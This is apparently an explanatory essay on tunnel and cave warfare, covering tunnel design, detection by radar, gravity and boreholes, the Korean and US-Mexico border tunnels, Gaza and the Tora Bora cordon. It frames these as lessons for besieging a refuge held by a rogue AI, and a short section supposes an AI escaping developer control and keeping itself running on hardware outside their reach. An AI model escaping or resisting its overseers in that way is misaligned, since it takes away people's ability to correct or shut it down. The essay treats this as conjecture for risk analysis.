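# Besieging underground strongholds: tunnel and cave warfare from Iwo Jima to Gaza, and what it implies for a refuge held by a rogue AI

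## What an underground stronghold is and how it can be attacked

An underground stronghold is a group of tunnels, caves or deep basements that an armed force holds against an attacker on the surface. The soil, rock or concrete overhead protects the defenders from weapons and hides what they are doing. People have used tunnels and caves to shelter from attackers and strike back at them for at least 3,000 years, according to the Hudson Institute's *Notes From the Underground*. The U.S. Army manual *Subterranean Operations* (2019) puts the number of known underground facilities worldwide at more than 10,000, but does not separate military sites from civilian ones.

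Tunnels have served attackers too. Medieval besiegers dug beneath castle walls, propped up the tunnel roof with timber, then burned the props to bring the wall down. In the American Civil War, Union troops exploded gunpowder in tunnels under the Confederate lines at Vicksburg and Petersburg. This tactic, called mining, is used against fortifications on the surface. In the siege of an underground stronghold, the defenders are below, and the attackers above usually have more troops, more aircraft and better sensors, but these advantages have often failed to bring a quick result. Compared with a position in the open, it is harder to determine how long the defenders can hold out, which means of attack work, and when the stronghold has stopped functioning.

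### Why weaker forces go underground

A strong army fights best when it can see its enemy from a distance and hit what it sees, and a few metres of earth interfere with both. According to the U.S. Army, forces with weaker technology go underground to preserve their fighting strength and prolong the war, hoping to wear the stronger side down. Tunnels also give them some control over the pace of the fighting, because once attackers enter, the defenders can choose when to fight and when to withdraw.

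Israel encountered this in southern Lebanon in 2006. After Israeli troops left the area in 2000, the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah built tunnels, bunkers and observation posts there and stocked them with rockets, anti-tank missiles, food, water and medical supplies. When war broke out, Israeli aircraft and artillery struck bridges, roads, command posts and launch sites, but Hezbollah kept firing more than 100 rockets a day. The ground troops who followed knew little about what they would face. "We expected a tent and three Kalashnikovs," one Israeli soldier recalled in the U.S. Army's account of the war. Instead, they found a hydraulic steel door with a well-equipped tunnel network behind it.

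Concealment can matter as much as depth. *The Tunnels in Gaza* (Hecht, 2015) explains that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of South Vietnam, used their tunnels mainly to hide. American and South Vietnamese forces could do almost nothing against the tunnels unless they found an entrance and sent in specially trained soldiers.

Drones have given armies of every size another reason to dig. *Subterranean Operations* (Andrews, 2025), a study of Israeli experience in Gaza for the U.S. Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, cites the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian forces relied on trenches and gun positions that were easy to see from the air. Azerbaijan found them with drones, attacked them and won quickly. Andrews thinks Armenia would have fared much better with underground positions, which is plausible but untestable. In Ukraine, drones have since pushed headquarters and equipment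 underground.

A force in tunnels is protected, but it sees little of the surface, its radios work badly, and it cannot easily hold the streets or fields above. It mostly gains time. Boyer (2025), in *Use of Subterranean Infrastructure in Contemporary Conflicts*, finds that underground sites delay attackers and support a stubborn defence of cities. Delay is most useful to a garrison that is waiting for something, such as a relief force, a ceasefire or a change of mind in the attacker's government.

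### The parts of a tunnel network and what its defenders need

A tunnel network is a set of connected underground passages, rooms and entrances, which may be dug, natural or part of an existing building. People enter through an opening in a hillside or down a shaft, which is a vertical or steep entrance from the surface. Builders hide these entrances inside houses, under camouflage nets or behind planted vegetation. A gallery, or horizontal stretch of tunnel, runs from the foot of the shaft. Galleries meet at junctions, where defenders can wait in ambush or escape along another route. An attacking unit can easily underestimate how many rooms and corridors lie ahead and run out of soldiers to guard the ones it has passed.

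Builders of stronger sites add protection against blast. Sharp turns in the galleries weaken a pressure wave and shorten the attacker's line of sight. Side chambers called bomb traps contain or divert an explosion, and valves in the air ducts snap shut when the pressure jumps. Blast doors close off the inner rooms, and a failed attempt to force a large one may jam it permanently. The most important rooms, such as command posts, are usually in the deepest part.

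The tunnels that the Palestinian armed movement Hamas built under Gaza show how large an underground stronghold can be. Andrews repeats reports of 350 to 450 miles of tunnel with 5,700 shafts, but does not say who compiled them. If the figures are right, the tunnels average one shaft per 100 to 130 metres. Fighters use the tunnels nearer the surface to move between ambush positions, with weapons placed in side branches. Deeper ones are larger and better built, with sleeping quarters, command centres and weapons stores, and some lie as far down as 230 feet (70 metres), according to the Modern War Institute's *What Can the IDF Do About Hamas Tunnels*. The tunnels do not all join up, although communication lines often link the separate parts, so an attacker who breaks one part may not have disabled its neighbour.

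The people inside need air before anything else. Normal air is about 21 per cent oxygen. According to the U.S. Army, people may begin to pant when the level falls to 17 per cent, they get dizzy and have headaches at 15 per cent, and below 9 per cent they lose consciousness and may die. Their breathing also adds carbon dioxide to the air, and gunfire and generators add carbon monoxide. Open shafts may be enough to ventilate a shallow tunnel, but a deep one usually needs fans, which need electricity.

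Defenders also need water, food, ammunition and somewhere for their waste to go. They need light, because ordinary night-vision goggles only amplify faint light and don't work in complete darkness. Where radio fails, orders have to reach them by wire or courier. Most garrisons also want a way out, and they can use an exit the attacker has not found to escape, bring in supplies or counterattack.

A garrison's endurance is how long its supplies will last, calculated by dividing its usable stock by its daily consumption. If 100 defenders have 9,000 litres of drinking water and each drinks three litres a day, they can last 30 days. If 200 civilians shelter with them, the same water lasts ten days. The item that runs out first sets the limit, so a garrison with a year's food and a week's water has an endurance of a week.

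Large sites get much of what they need from outside through power lines, communication cables, water pipes, air ducts and access roads, which engineers call umbilicals. An attacker who cuts these may stop the site from working without destroying it, an approach known as functional defeat. Some sites have their own generators, water tanks and air scrubbers, and can run for long periods without the umbilicals.

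### Caves, dug networks and basements

Natural caves require the least work, and a force can turn them into military positions fairly quickly. Their strength depends on the geology. Some caves sit in rock so solid that it needs no support, while others may collapse after a small disturbance. The occupants are also limited to the natural entrances unless they cut more.

Dug networks range from crawlways with bare earth walls to lined tunnels with drainage, lighting and ventilation. Their builders choose the route and the number of exits. With hand tools, they can work for years and leave few signs, because they move only a little earth at a time.

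Basements, subways and sewers are different because they were built for ordinary use and defenders moved in later. The U.S. Army notes that their depth or materials may allow them to survive military strikes even though they weren't designed to. Some industrial basements, however, were built for protection. The Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, Ukraine, stood over a network of Cold War tunnels and rooms meant to shelter its workers from nuclear attack.

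The most elaborate type is the purpose-built military facility, which the U.S. Army classes as shallow if it has up to 20 metres of ground above it and deep if it has more. Real sites mix the types. For example, a cave mouth may lead into a dug gallery and then a deep command post. Andrews observes that the shallower tunnels in Gaza resemble well-equipped dug networks, while the deeper ones resemble military facilities.

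The type of ground affects both the digging and the attack. Hard rock is slow to cut. Builders have to drill and blast it or bring in tunnelling machines, and the spoil they carry away could reveal the size of the works. But passages in hard rock need little lining and can lie very deep. A North Korean tunnel discovered under the border with South Korea in October 1978 was 1.1 miles long and ran through bedrock 240 feet down. Rock can also make tunnels easier to find, as vibration sensors have detected them better in the rock of Lebanon than in the sand of Gaza.

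Firm clay suits people with hand tools because they can cut it with a spade, and a narrow passage will often stand without lining. Clay also lets water through far more slowly than sand does, so a flooded passage takes longer to drain.

Sand is easy to dig but caves in without support, so Hamas had to reinforce its tunnels. Andrews reports that prefabricated concrete panels lying around can be a sign that an entrance is near. The loose ground also soaked up much of the seawater that Israeli forces used to try to flood the tunnels. Engineers need different explosives and methods to collapse a tunnel in sand than in rock.

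Builders can use reinforced concrete to make a strong shelter close to the surface. They dig an open pit, pour thick walls and a roof, and put the earth back on top. The pit and machines are visible from above during construction, but decades later nothing may show. Such a shelter relies more on the strength of its roof than on depth, so an attacker's weapons have to get through less ground, then harder material.

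### The means of attack

An attacker has five main means:

- Bombing uses aircraft or artillery to collapse the galleries or kill the people in them, sometimes with munitions that burrow before they explode.
- Assault sends soldiers, dogs or robots through the entrances to take the network passage by passage.
- Flooding fills the galleries with water to drive out the defenders or make the space unusable.
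- Sealing closes the entrances, or fills the galleries with rubble, earth or concrete.
- Blockade cuts off supply to the surrounded stronghold until the stocks inside run out.

Armies usually combine these methods. Daphné Richemond-Barak, a scholar of underground warfare, told NPR that she expected Israel to do so in Gaza (*The Hamas tunnels a wildcard in the Gaza fighting*, 2023). She added that most military doctrines advise against sending soldiers into tunnels because it is so dangerous.

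The U.S. Army gives its troops much the same advice. A unit that comes across a tunnel network on the way to another objective may go around it, suppress it with fire, post troops to watch its entrances, or close them. Clearing it, which means removing every enemy inside, takes the most time and resources and usually requires an order from a higher headquarters. The Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013), since replaced by a newer manual, already contained the general rule that clearing an enemy from an area takes more combat power than containing him there. A besieger has less choice than an army passing through, because the stronghold is the objective. In Gaza, according to Andrews, Israeli forces concentrated on closing and clearing tunnels because the network was central to Hamas's defence and held hostages.

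These methods also require different knowledge of the site. A bomber crew needs to know the position and depth of a gallery, while an assault force can start with a single entrance. Sealing and blockade require more knowledge, because one undiscovered shaft can defeat either. The U.S. Army tells commanders to assume that finding every entrance may be impossible.

### Destroyed, neutralised or contained

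Reports from a siege often use "destroyed", "neutralised" and "contained" interchangeably. Suppose a network has twenty shafts and a command room 30 metres down. If bombs collapse one gallery, that gallery is destroyed, but the command room may keep working by another route. If the attacker then cuts the room's power and cables, nobody can send orders from it, so it is neutralised as a command post even though its walls still stand. If the attacker had instead surrounded the whole site with troops and waited, the network would be contained. Its defenders could not leave or bring in help, but they could still eat, sleep, fight and perhaps talk to the outside world.

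Neutralising a stronghold means stopping it from serving its defenders, whether or not it is physically destroyed. Destruction, neutralisation and containment can all be reversed. Defenders have to dig a destroyed gallery again, but they can restore a neutralised site with a generator, a new cable or a reopened shaft. A contained garrison can move freely again as soon as the ring around it opens.

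Military usage adds to the confusion. In *FM 3-90*, the U.S. Army's tactics manual of May 2023, to neutralise an enemy is to make it incapable of interfering with an operation, an effect that may last only a few hours. To destroy an enemy force is to make it physically unable to fight until it is rebuilt. An army can destroy a battalion in that sense and leave all its tunnels usable. "Contain" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. In general tactics it covers surrounding an enemy or holding it in place, but for underground sites the U.S. Army applies it to a facility whose entrances its engineers have closed so that neither side can use it. Calling that site "sealed" is clearer, and keeps "contained" for one whose defenders cannot get past the troops outside.

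### Why the question arises for AI

Some writers on AI risk think that a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control and against the wishes of its developers and society, could come to hold a protected site and keep running there on hardware its opponents do not control. Its opponents might be unable to destroy such a refuge outright because it is too deep or has too many people in or near it. They might still be able to besiege it, because computers need electricity and cooling much as a garrison needs air and water. This is conjecture, with no case to study, so the closest evidence comes from sieges of human defenders, who differ from a computer system in important ways.

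## Finding and mapping hidden tunnels

Attackers have to work out where a tunnel network runs before they can bomb it, seal it or be sure they have surrounded it. Instruments are of limited help because they detect tunnels indirectly, through changes in things such as radio echoes, gravity or the way vibrations travel, and pipes, wet soil and old wells can cause the same changes. In many of the best-known discoveries, a tip, a defector or luck helped at least as much as the instruments did.

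### Radar and gravity measurements from the surface

Ground-penetrating radar sends short radio pulses into the ground and records the echoes. Radio waves travel more slowly in soil than in air, and part of a pulse reflects wherever the speed changes sharply, such as at the roof of an empty tunnel. As an operator pulls the radar along a line on the surface, the echo time shortens until the tunnel is directly below and then lengthens again, so the tunnel appears on the screen as an arch.

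Operators calculate the depth of an object from the echo's delay. In the loam of a test site in Islamabad, Pakistan, radar waves travelled about 8.5 centimetres per nanosecond, so an echo that returned after 25 nanoseconds had come from about 1.06 metres down. Wet clay and salty ground can absorb the pulse within a metre or two, while dry sand and solid rock let it travel much farther. Lowering the frequency extends the radar's reach but makes the image coarser. At the 250 megahertz used in Islamabad, the wavelength in the soil was 34 centimetres. At 25 megahertz it would be 3.4 metres, which is wider than most tunnels, and a small tunnel would return only a faint echo.

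Junaid, Khan and Ahmed (2026), in *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring*, describe a test they ran in early 2025 to help protect fuel pipelines from thieves. Three people dug each of three tunnels by hand in about a week. The main one was 0.6 metres wide and a metre high, with its roof 0.9 to 1.4 metres down. Before the digging, the researchers surveyed the ground with radar and trained software to reproduce the images. Afterwards, the software reproduced images of ordinary ground well and images of the tunnel badly, so a large error triggered an alarm. It gave an alarm at all 29 marked crossings of the tunnel. A simpler method, which compared each image with the average one, found 20.

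A besieger would have a harder job. All 29 crossings went over the same tunnel, and the researchers had the software search only the depths where they knew the tunnel lay. They marked a crossing only where a person could see the arch, so the software never had to find a tunnel that a trained eye would miss. They also had a record of the undisturbed ground, which an attacker who arrives years after the digging usually lacks. The other two tunnels produced no clear arch, even though their roofs were only about 1.5 and 2 metres down, and the deepest tunnels reported in Gaza are at 70 metres.

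Microgravity surveys avoid absorption because they send nothing into the ground. Gravity is very slightly weaker above a cavity because the air in it weighs less than the soil it replaced. For a long tunnel one metre wide and two metres high, in soil of twice the density of water, the difference is about 11 microgal at a depth of five metres. A microgal is roughly a billionth of normal gravity, and good portable instruments repeat their readings to within about five microgal. At 20 metres the difference falls below three microgal, which is within the instruments' error. Buildings, hills and changes in groundwater also alter the reading, and a crew has to stop and measure carefully at every point, which is difficult under fire.

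### Vibration sensors and fibre-optic cables

Seismic crews can strike the ground with a hammer or a falling weight and record the waves with a row of sensors called geophones. A cavity scatters some of the waves and delays others. The crew can also leave the sensors in place and listen for drills, picks, blasting or footsteps. Acoustic sensing works similarly, using microphones to pick up sound in the ground or in a borehole.

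Listening can detect tunnels much deeper than radar can, especially in rock, which carries vibration well. Loose sand absorbs vibration, which helps explain why the sensors did better in Lebanon than in Gaza. Traffic, generators and shellfire can drown out the sound of digging, and The Media Line's *Why Are 60% of Gaza's Tunnels Intact, and Can Israel Destroy Them?* notes that seismic and acoustic readings are hard to interpret in dense cities. Diggers can use hand tools or stop work when they suspect someone is listening. A finished tunnel in which nobody is moving makes no noise, so passive sensors are better at detecting new digging at a border than at finding an old network.

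A single buried fibre-optic cable can detect vibration along many kilometres, replacing thousands of separate sensors. A device at one end sends pulses of laser light down the glass, and tiny flaws along the fibre scatter a little of it back. Vibration stretches the glass slightly and changes the returning light. The delay between pulse and return gives the location of the vibration. Light travels about 200 metres through the fibre in a microsecond, so a change that arrives ten microseconds after the pulse came from one kilometre away, since the light had to travel out and back. The cable shares the weaknesses of other listening devices and needs firm contact with the soil. Somebody also has to bury it beforehand, which a besieger can do more easily around a stronghold than above it.

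### Boreholes

Drilling is slow, but it can settle whether an alarm is real. If the drill bit suddenly drops, or the water that cools it drains away, the crew has probably hit a cavity and can lower a camera to check. To be sure of hitting a gallery two metres wide somewhere along a one-kilometre line, though, a crew would need about 500 holes, or 25 kilometres of drilling if the gallery might be 50 metres down. Even then, a hole that stops short or drifts to one side may miss the gallery.

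Cross-borehole radar lets crews search a kilometre with about 51 holes, drilled 20 metres apart, instead of 500. They lower a transmitter into one hole and a receiver into another, then compare signals at a series of depths. A radio signal takes roughly 167 nanoseconds to cross 20 metres of granite, but it can arrive up to ten nanoseconds earlier if two metres of the path are air. The method suits dry, solid rock at almost any depth a drill can reach. In wet clay the signal may fade before it reaches the second hole, and natural fractures or caves can look like a tunnel.

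### How false alarms overwhelm a search

Even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms if tunnels are rare. Suppose searchers divide a district into 10,000 cells, and 10 of them have a tunnel underneath. Their sensor gives an alarm in 90 per cent of the cells with tunnels and 1 per cent of the cells without. It will detect about 9 of the 10 cells with tunnels and give about 100 false alarms, so the searchers will have to check about 12 cells, on average, for each one that has a tunnel.

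Ground conditions can make false alarms much more common. Junaid and colleagues got false alarms in 1.6 per cent of images on a plot similar to their main site, but in 9.3 per cent on an irrigated plot nearby, probably because wet soil above dry soil reflected the radar. At the higher rate, the imaginary district would produce 929 false alarms. Resetting the alarm level with a short survey of the wet plot reduced the rate to 4.2 per cent, which is still too high for a wide search. Their main site had five isolated false alarms in about 115 metres of normal ground, or 43 per kilometre, although that figure is uncertain because the stretch was so short.

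A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If searchers recheck the 109 alarms with an equally accurate sensor whose errors are independent, they keep about 8 real finds and 1 false one. In practice the errors often coincide. For example, a forgotten drain is a real cavity, so it can cause a false alarm on both radar and gravity instruments.

Information from people shrinks the area to be searched, which can make the original sensor quite practical even though it was almost useless across the whole district. If an informant narrows the search to 100 cells that contain one tunnel, the sensor will give about one false alarm and have a 90 per cent chance of finding the tunnel, so nearly half of its alarms will be real.

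### Four tunnels under the Korean border

The search for North Korean tunnels shows how tips and instruments work together, and how long finding a tunnel can take. In November 1974, a South Korean patrol in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two Koreas, noticed vapour rising from the ground. The soldiers dug down to a shallow tunnel and came under fire from the North. A few days later, an explosion in the tunnel killed two officers who were exploring it, one American and one South Korean.

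The other three tunnels were much deeper. South Korean soldiers had heard blasting below ground before engineers drilled into one of them in March 1975. Kim Bu-song, a North Korean defector who had worked on the tunnels, told the South that there was another near Panmunjom. He could give the engineers an area to search but not the exact route. They sank about a hundred boreholes and put water-filled pipes in them. In June 1978, an underground blast threw water out of one of the pipes. The engineers then dug their own tunnel towards the spot and broke into the North Korean one in October, four years after Kim defected.

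Searchers found the last known tunnel in March 1990, about 145 metres below the mountains farther east, after more drilling and more reports from defectors. By then, Korean and American teams were also using cross-borehole radar along the zone. Defectors have spoken of many other tunnels, but nobody has confirmed one since. There may be no others, or the remaining ones may be quiet and the searchers may have drilled in the wrong places, and we can't determine which from the boreholes.

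### Smuggling tunnels under the U.S.-Mexico border

American border agencies have found far more tunnels, and their records better show what ordinary searching achieves. A 2012 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *CBP's Strategy to Address Illicit Cross-Border Tunnels*, reports that officials had found more than 140 since 1990. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had no technology that could detect them routinely and accurately. It had surveyed commercial products and found none that met its needs.

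Agents instead adapted the search to the type of tunnel. They looked for shallow, crudely built tunnels by patrolling for the sinkholes that often form above them. In places such as Nogales, Arizona, where smugglers connect their tunnels to storm drains and sewers, teams patrolled and mapped the pipes. For the long, well-built tunnels of San Diego, where the clay-like soil is good for digging and warehouses hide both ends, agents relied on criminal investigations. The agency also mapped high-risk areas based on soil conditions, geography and earlier finds, which is an inexpensive way to narrow the search.

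*Border Security* (2017), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 67 tunnels discovered in fiscal years 2011 to 2016, all on the border with Mexico and 62 of them in the Tucson and San Diego sectors. Annual discoveries fell from 18 to 9 over the period, which could mean less digging, less searching or better concealment. The Cato Institute's *CBP Has Found 40 Tunnels Under Trump's Border Wall* reports that discoveries reached a later peak of 11 in 2020, while the government was building a taller wall.

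GAO reported that the agencies had not used their records to assess which approaches worked, whether technology, investigation or patrols, so the evidence on what share of these tunnels agents found through informants or by chance is mostly testimony. Edward Turner, who led a Homeland Security project on detection technology, said that discoveries typically came from human intelligence, according to Worldcrunch, a news site. David Masters, an adviser at the department, said that agents find tunnels "through intelligence or by accident". His examples in iHLS's *Not easy to detect a tunnel* include a sniffer dog, paid informers and a loaded truck sinking into the desert. Both men worked on the technology and had some reason to promote it, which makes their pessimism more convincing.

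Individual cases fit their account. HeraldNet's *Technology not best way to find illegal tunnels* reports that a tip led agents to a San Diego tunnel 2,400 feet long and up to 90 feet deep, then the longest known on the border. Investigators used similar methods twenty years later. In December 2025, they noticed that a San Diego shop had few customers, yet people kept carrying empty suitcases out of it, according to The Ritz Herald's *Homeland Security Task Force Shuts Down Elaborate Cross-Border Drug Tunnel* (2026). They watched the shop for months, then stopped several vehicles and found more than a tonne of cocaine. They found the tunnel entrance only when they searched the building. It was under the floor and served by a hydraulic lift. At more than 16 metres deep, according to Panamericana's *Descubren túnel de casi 600 metros usado para tráfico de cocaína*, the tunnel was well beyond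 the reach of the radar in the Islamabad test.

Technology has sometimes helped find tunnels. The U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration's *Longest cross-border tunnel discovered in San Diego* credits the discovery to a mix of technology, intelligence and community outreach over several years, but does not separate their contributions. The government is still seeking better instruments. A law of December 2022, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ordered CBP to write a plan that promotes new ways to find tunnels. In July 2026, Diario de Yucatán's *Narcotúneles de México a EE.UU., en la mira de Trump* reported that the United States would spend millions on finding and destroying them.

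A besieging army cannot fully copy these police methods. Smugglers have to move goods through a shop or warehouse repeatedly, and investigators can watch for months. A garrison that stocked its tunnels before the siege may give few such signs, and the fighting hides those it does give. An Israeli officer quoted in Israel Hayom's *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* said that, among ruined neighbourhoods, it is hard to tell a man digging a tunnel from one clearing sand to recover his belongings.

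### Israel's barrier and the search in the north

Israel had a strong reason to improve detection after Hamas fighters used tunnels to enter its territory during the 2014 war. The army set up a tunnel-detection laboratory of fewer than ten soldiers at its Gaza Division base, according to Small Wars Journal. Geologists, physicists and mathematicians from Israeli universities joined the soldiers, and the army's signals intelligence unit helped. The group worked beside the border because its members had concluded they needed to test equipment repeatedly in the field.

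Israel also built an underground barrier, which narrows the search from a broad area to a line. The barrier, completed in December 2021, is a reinforced concrete wall with sensors that runs about 65 kilometres along the Gaza border. The government has kept its depth secret. Builders cut a narrow trench, filled it with clay slurry to hold up the sides, lowered in steel cages and pumped in concrete. The trench severed any tunnel in its path. Anyone digging a new tunnel across the border has to go under the wall or break through it, close to the sensors.

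When Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, its fighters broke through the surface fence. In early 2026, the head of the Israeli Southern Command's underground warfare branch told Israel Hayom that no raid had come through a cross-border tunnel since then, and credited the barrier and its deterrent effect. He was speaking about his own field, and the absence of raids is not strong proof, because Hamas was also fighting a ground invasion and had less need to reach Israel to find Israeli soldiers. Still, the attackers' use of the surface route suggests that the barrier had at least made tunnels less attractive.

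The northern border had no such underground wall. Israeli residents had reported sounds of digging for years, but the army had searched without finding a tunnel. It announced Operation Northern Shield in December 2018, and by mid-January 2019 it said it had found six tunnels dug by Hezbollah from Lebanon. The deepest was about 55 metres down. United Nations peacekeepers confirmed that at least two of the tunnels crossed the boundary. TV7 Israel News attributes the success to reasoning about where Hezbollah would dig, followed by intelligence work. Crews then drilled at the suspected places. Their task was easier than a besieger's in a city, because they were looking for a few long passages through rock, heading towards known villages, and nobody was shooting at them.

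### From one shaft to a map

Yehuda Kfir, an Israeli engineer who specialises in underground warfare, told The Media Line that nobody can know what lies beneath a shaft by looking at its opening. It may lead to a storage pit, a single gallery or a junction with several branches, or it may not belong to the tunnel network at all. The first two "tunnel shafts" that one Israeli brigade blew up in Gaza turned out to be agricultural pumping shafts, according to Israel Hayom.

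The only reliable way to trace a gallery is to send a soldier, dog or robot along it. Satellite navigation does not work underground, so mappers measure distances and turns from the entrance, and small errors grow. If a compass bearing is wrong by one degree, the position after 500 metres is wrong by almost nine metres, and a crew drilling from the surface would miss a two-metre gallery. Mappers can correct the error when they reach another shaft and compare its position with a satellite reading above ground.

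Defenders also hide tunnel branches. An Israeli engineer officer described knocking on tunnel walls, hearing a hollow sound and opening up a passage behind. In another tunnel, soldiers took 12 hours to clear a wall of sacks that reached from floor to ceiling. A map of one level is not enough. The Israeli army says it found about 200 tunnels along nine kilometres of the border between Gaza and Egypt, some directly beneath others. In June 2025, barricades in a kilometre-long smuggling tunnel at San Diego slowed U.S. agents as they moved towards the Mexican end, according to The Watch's *Border Patrol, Mexican authorities destroy large tunnel on border* (2025).

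Captured records can save much of this work, whether they are construction plans, supply lists or a guard roster that includes a post the searchers didn't know about. In May 2024, Israeli analysts watched security-camera footage from a captured hard drive and saw men lowering bodies into a shaft. Soldiers found the shaft, disarmed a bomb hidden in the wall by the entrance and recovered the bodies of three people killed on 7 October. The footage pinpointed only the shaft, so the soldiers still had to search the passages below by hand.

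Prisoners can describe what a tunnel plan leaves out, such as which doors are booby-trapped or which passage the garrison still uses. But a fighter may know only his own sector, a labourer may remember a route that others have since blocked, and either may lie. Interrogators therefore compare accounts from people who could not have agreed on a story, and look for details that drilling or exploration can check. If three prisoners independently describe a workshop under the same street, drilling there is worthwhile even if radar shows nothing.

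Such leads can still take a long time to follow. The Israeli army spent a year and a half searching tunnels for the body of Hadar Goldin, an officer whom Hamas had killed in 2014. Each new piece of intelligence led to more boreholes. One commander said his troops had worked through about 10 kilometres of tunnel, opening, searching and closing one concrete slab after another. The army did not find the body, which Hamas returned in November 2025.

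The network can change during the search. Israeli officers say Hamas crews dug an average of 6 to 11 metres a day before the war and have since slowed considerably. At the old rate, one crew could add 180 to 330 metres in a month, and a bypass around a blocked passage may need only a few metres of digging. The Israeli army has marked thousands of shafts in Gaza, far more than it expected before the war, and its officers said in early 2026 that the depth and length of new finds still surprised them.

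## Surrounding the stronghold: Tora Bora, December 2001

An attacker who can't find every exit from an underground stronghold can try to surround the whole area with a cordon, a ring of troops, sensors and barriers meant to stop movement in or out. In December 2001, American forces and Afghan militias attacked Tora Bora, a group of caves and bunkers in eastern Afghanistan where Osama bin Laden had gathered the fighters of al-Qaeda, the group behind the 11 September attacks. They took the caves within about two weeks, but bin Laden escaped because they never closed the routes south into Pakistan.

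### The mountain and its defenders

Tora Bora is in the Spin Ghar, or White Mountains, about 40 kilometres south of Jalalabad and only 12 kilometres from Pakistan, according to the official U.S. Army history *Operation Enduring Freedom* (Folse 2022). The battlefield was roughly 9.5 by 10 kilometres, among peaks of 12,000 feet (about 3,700 metres), according to the U.S. Special Operations Command's official history (USSOCOM 2007).

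Bin Laden knew Tora Bora well. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009) describes how he brought in heavy equipment during the 1980s war against the Soviet Union, enlarged the natural caves and dug tunnels between them. After he returned to Afghanistan in 1996, he took his children on long hikes in the area and learned the old smuggling trails into Pakistan.

The attackers never knew how many men they faced. USSOCOM gives estimates of 250 to 2,000, while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found estimates of 500 to 3,000, with a consensus of about 1,000.

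In late November 2001, British newspapers described an enormous fortress hollowed out of the mountain, with hydroelectric power, ventilation and room for a thousand men, and one printed a cutaway drawing. When a television interviewer showed the drawing to Donald Rumsfeld, the U.S. Defense Secretary, he replied that there were many such places. Soldiers found mostly small natural caves, some propped with timber, along with bunkers and ammunition stores. One Special Forces sergeant put the largest cave at about 10 by 24 feet (3 by 7 metres). A journalist who visited bin Laden at Tora Bora in 1996 had already written of a "humble cave" with basic heating, according to Military Wiki. The Senate report of 2009 still mentioned rooms said to lie 350 feet inside the granite.

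Fighters at Tora Bora could leave any of hundreds of small caves and walk over a ridge, so a cordon had to surround the whole mountain. If the stronghold had been a single fortress, troops might have had only a few large doors to watch.

### The attack from the north

American aircraft began bombing in the last week of November and made as many as 100 strikes a day. On 7 and 8 December, a Special Forces team of 13 set up two observation posts on the northern ridges to direct the strikes. Task Force 11, a group of about 50 American and British special operators, then took over command of the battle. USSOCOM reports that strikes called in from the two posts kept al-Qaeda from moving north, but no troops were in place to stop it from moving south.

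Most of the attackers on the ground were Afghans. Hazarat Ali and Haji Zaman commanded 2,000 to 2,500 men between them, and their followers feuded so often that the Americans feared the two groups would shoot at each other. Because it was Ramadan, the militiamen fasted all day and left the mountain each evening to eat, and al-Qaeda fighters moved back into the positions they had lost.

On the afternoon of 10 December, Ali's men reported that they had surrounded bin Laden. Task Force 11 sent 33 soldiers towards the front in six pickup trucks. Halfway up a steep track, they met Ali coming down with his men. He promised to turn round at the bottom of the hill, but he didn't return that night. Two Americans who had gone ahead with him came under fire, and the Afghans around them fled. The soldiers in the trucks had to give up the hunt for bin Laden so that they could recover the two Americans.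 *How Bin Laden Escaped in 2001* (Barzilai, 2013) appears to describe the same evening. In that account, the CIA had used a radio transmission to fix bin Laden's position to within ten metres.

During the night, two Task Force 11 soldiers at an observation post had seen where al-Qaeda's mortars and machine guns were, and they helped direct air strikes for 17 hours. The defenders fell back. On the afternoon of 11 December, Zaman announced that the defenders wanted to surrender and needed a 12-hour ceasefire to climb down. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, refused to support a ceasefire, but the special operators reluctantly paused the bombing for several hours to avoid hitting men who were giving up. Nobody had surrendered by morning.

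According to intelligence estimates cited by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, as many as 800 fighters escaped that night. That number is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The commander of Task Force 11 estimated about 250 dead. Together, 800 escapes and 250 deaths would account for the whole garrison if it had numbered 1,000, yet some fighters held out for several more days. Bin Laden later claimed that 300 men had survived the bombing with him. Either the garrison was larger than most people thought or some of the estimates are wrong.

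Ali's men finally stayed on the mountain overnight on 14 December, and he declared victory on the 17th. They had taken only about 20 prisoners in the last days. According to most accounts, bin Laden left between 14 and 16 December, on foot and horseback, with help from Afghans and Pakistanis he had paid in advance, though Folse notes that one of bin Laden's associates put the departure in the first week of the month.

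### How many guards a cordon needs

The edge of the battlefield that USSOCOM describes is about 39 kilometres long on a map, and longer on foot because of the slopes. Suppose each post has four guards on duty and each guard works eight hours a day, so the post needs three shifts. The number of guards then depends on how far apart the posts are:

| Distance between posts | Posts | Guards on duty | Guards in all |
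|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 98 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 200 metres | 195 | 780 | 2,340 |
| 100 metres | 390 | 1,560 | 4,680 |

Guard posts 400 metres apart may be close enough in daylight on open ground, but at night on a broken slope, a man could walk unseen between posts 100 metres apart unless the guards had thermal sights. If the besieger moves the ring out by two kilometres on every side to get the guards away from the defenders' fire, the ring grows to about 55 kilometres and needs about 40 per cent more people.

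The besieger can save troops by guarding only the usable paths. In an essay reprinted by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Michael O'Hanlon, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, counted 100 to 150 escape routes along the 25 miles (40 kilometres) of border nearest Tora Bora, or one every 270 to 400 metres. With twelve guards on each route, the besieger needs 1,200 to 1,800 people, plus a reserve to chase anyone who breaks through and crews to bring up food and carry out the wounded. O'Hanlon himself estimated 1,000 to 3,000. If the 63 special operators at Tora Bora had spread around the 39-kilometre edge in three shifts, they would have had one person on duty every 1.9 kilometres.

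A large surrounding force doesn't help much if the defenders know about a gap. Suppose there are 100 routes out, 99 of them guarded, and the guards on each have a 95 per cent chance of stopping a group that comes their way. A group that picks its route at random has about a 6 per cent chance of escape. If a local guide knows which route is open, the group will almost certainly get away.

Defenders can also split up. If 20 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of getting through, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A besieger who wants to destroy a force of 1,000 can accept that, since the guards would stop 19 of the 20 groups on average. If the aim is to catch one man, the cordon may stop almost every group and still fail completely.

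### The dispute over sending more American troops

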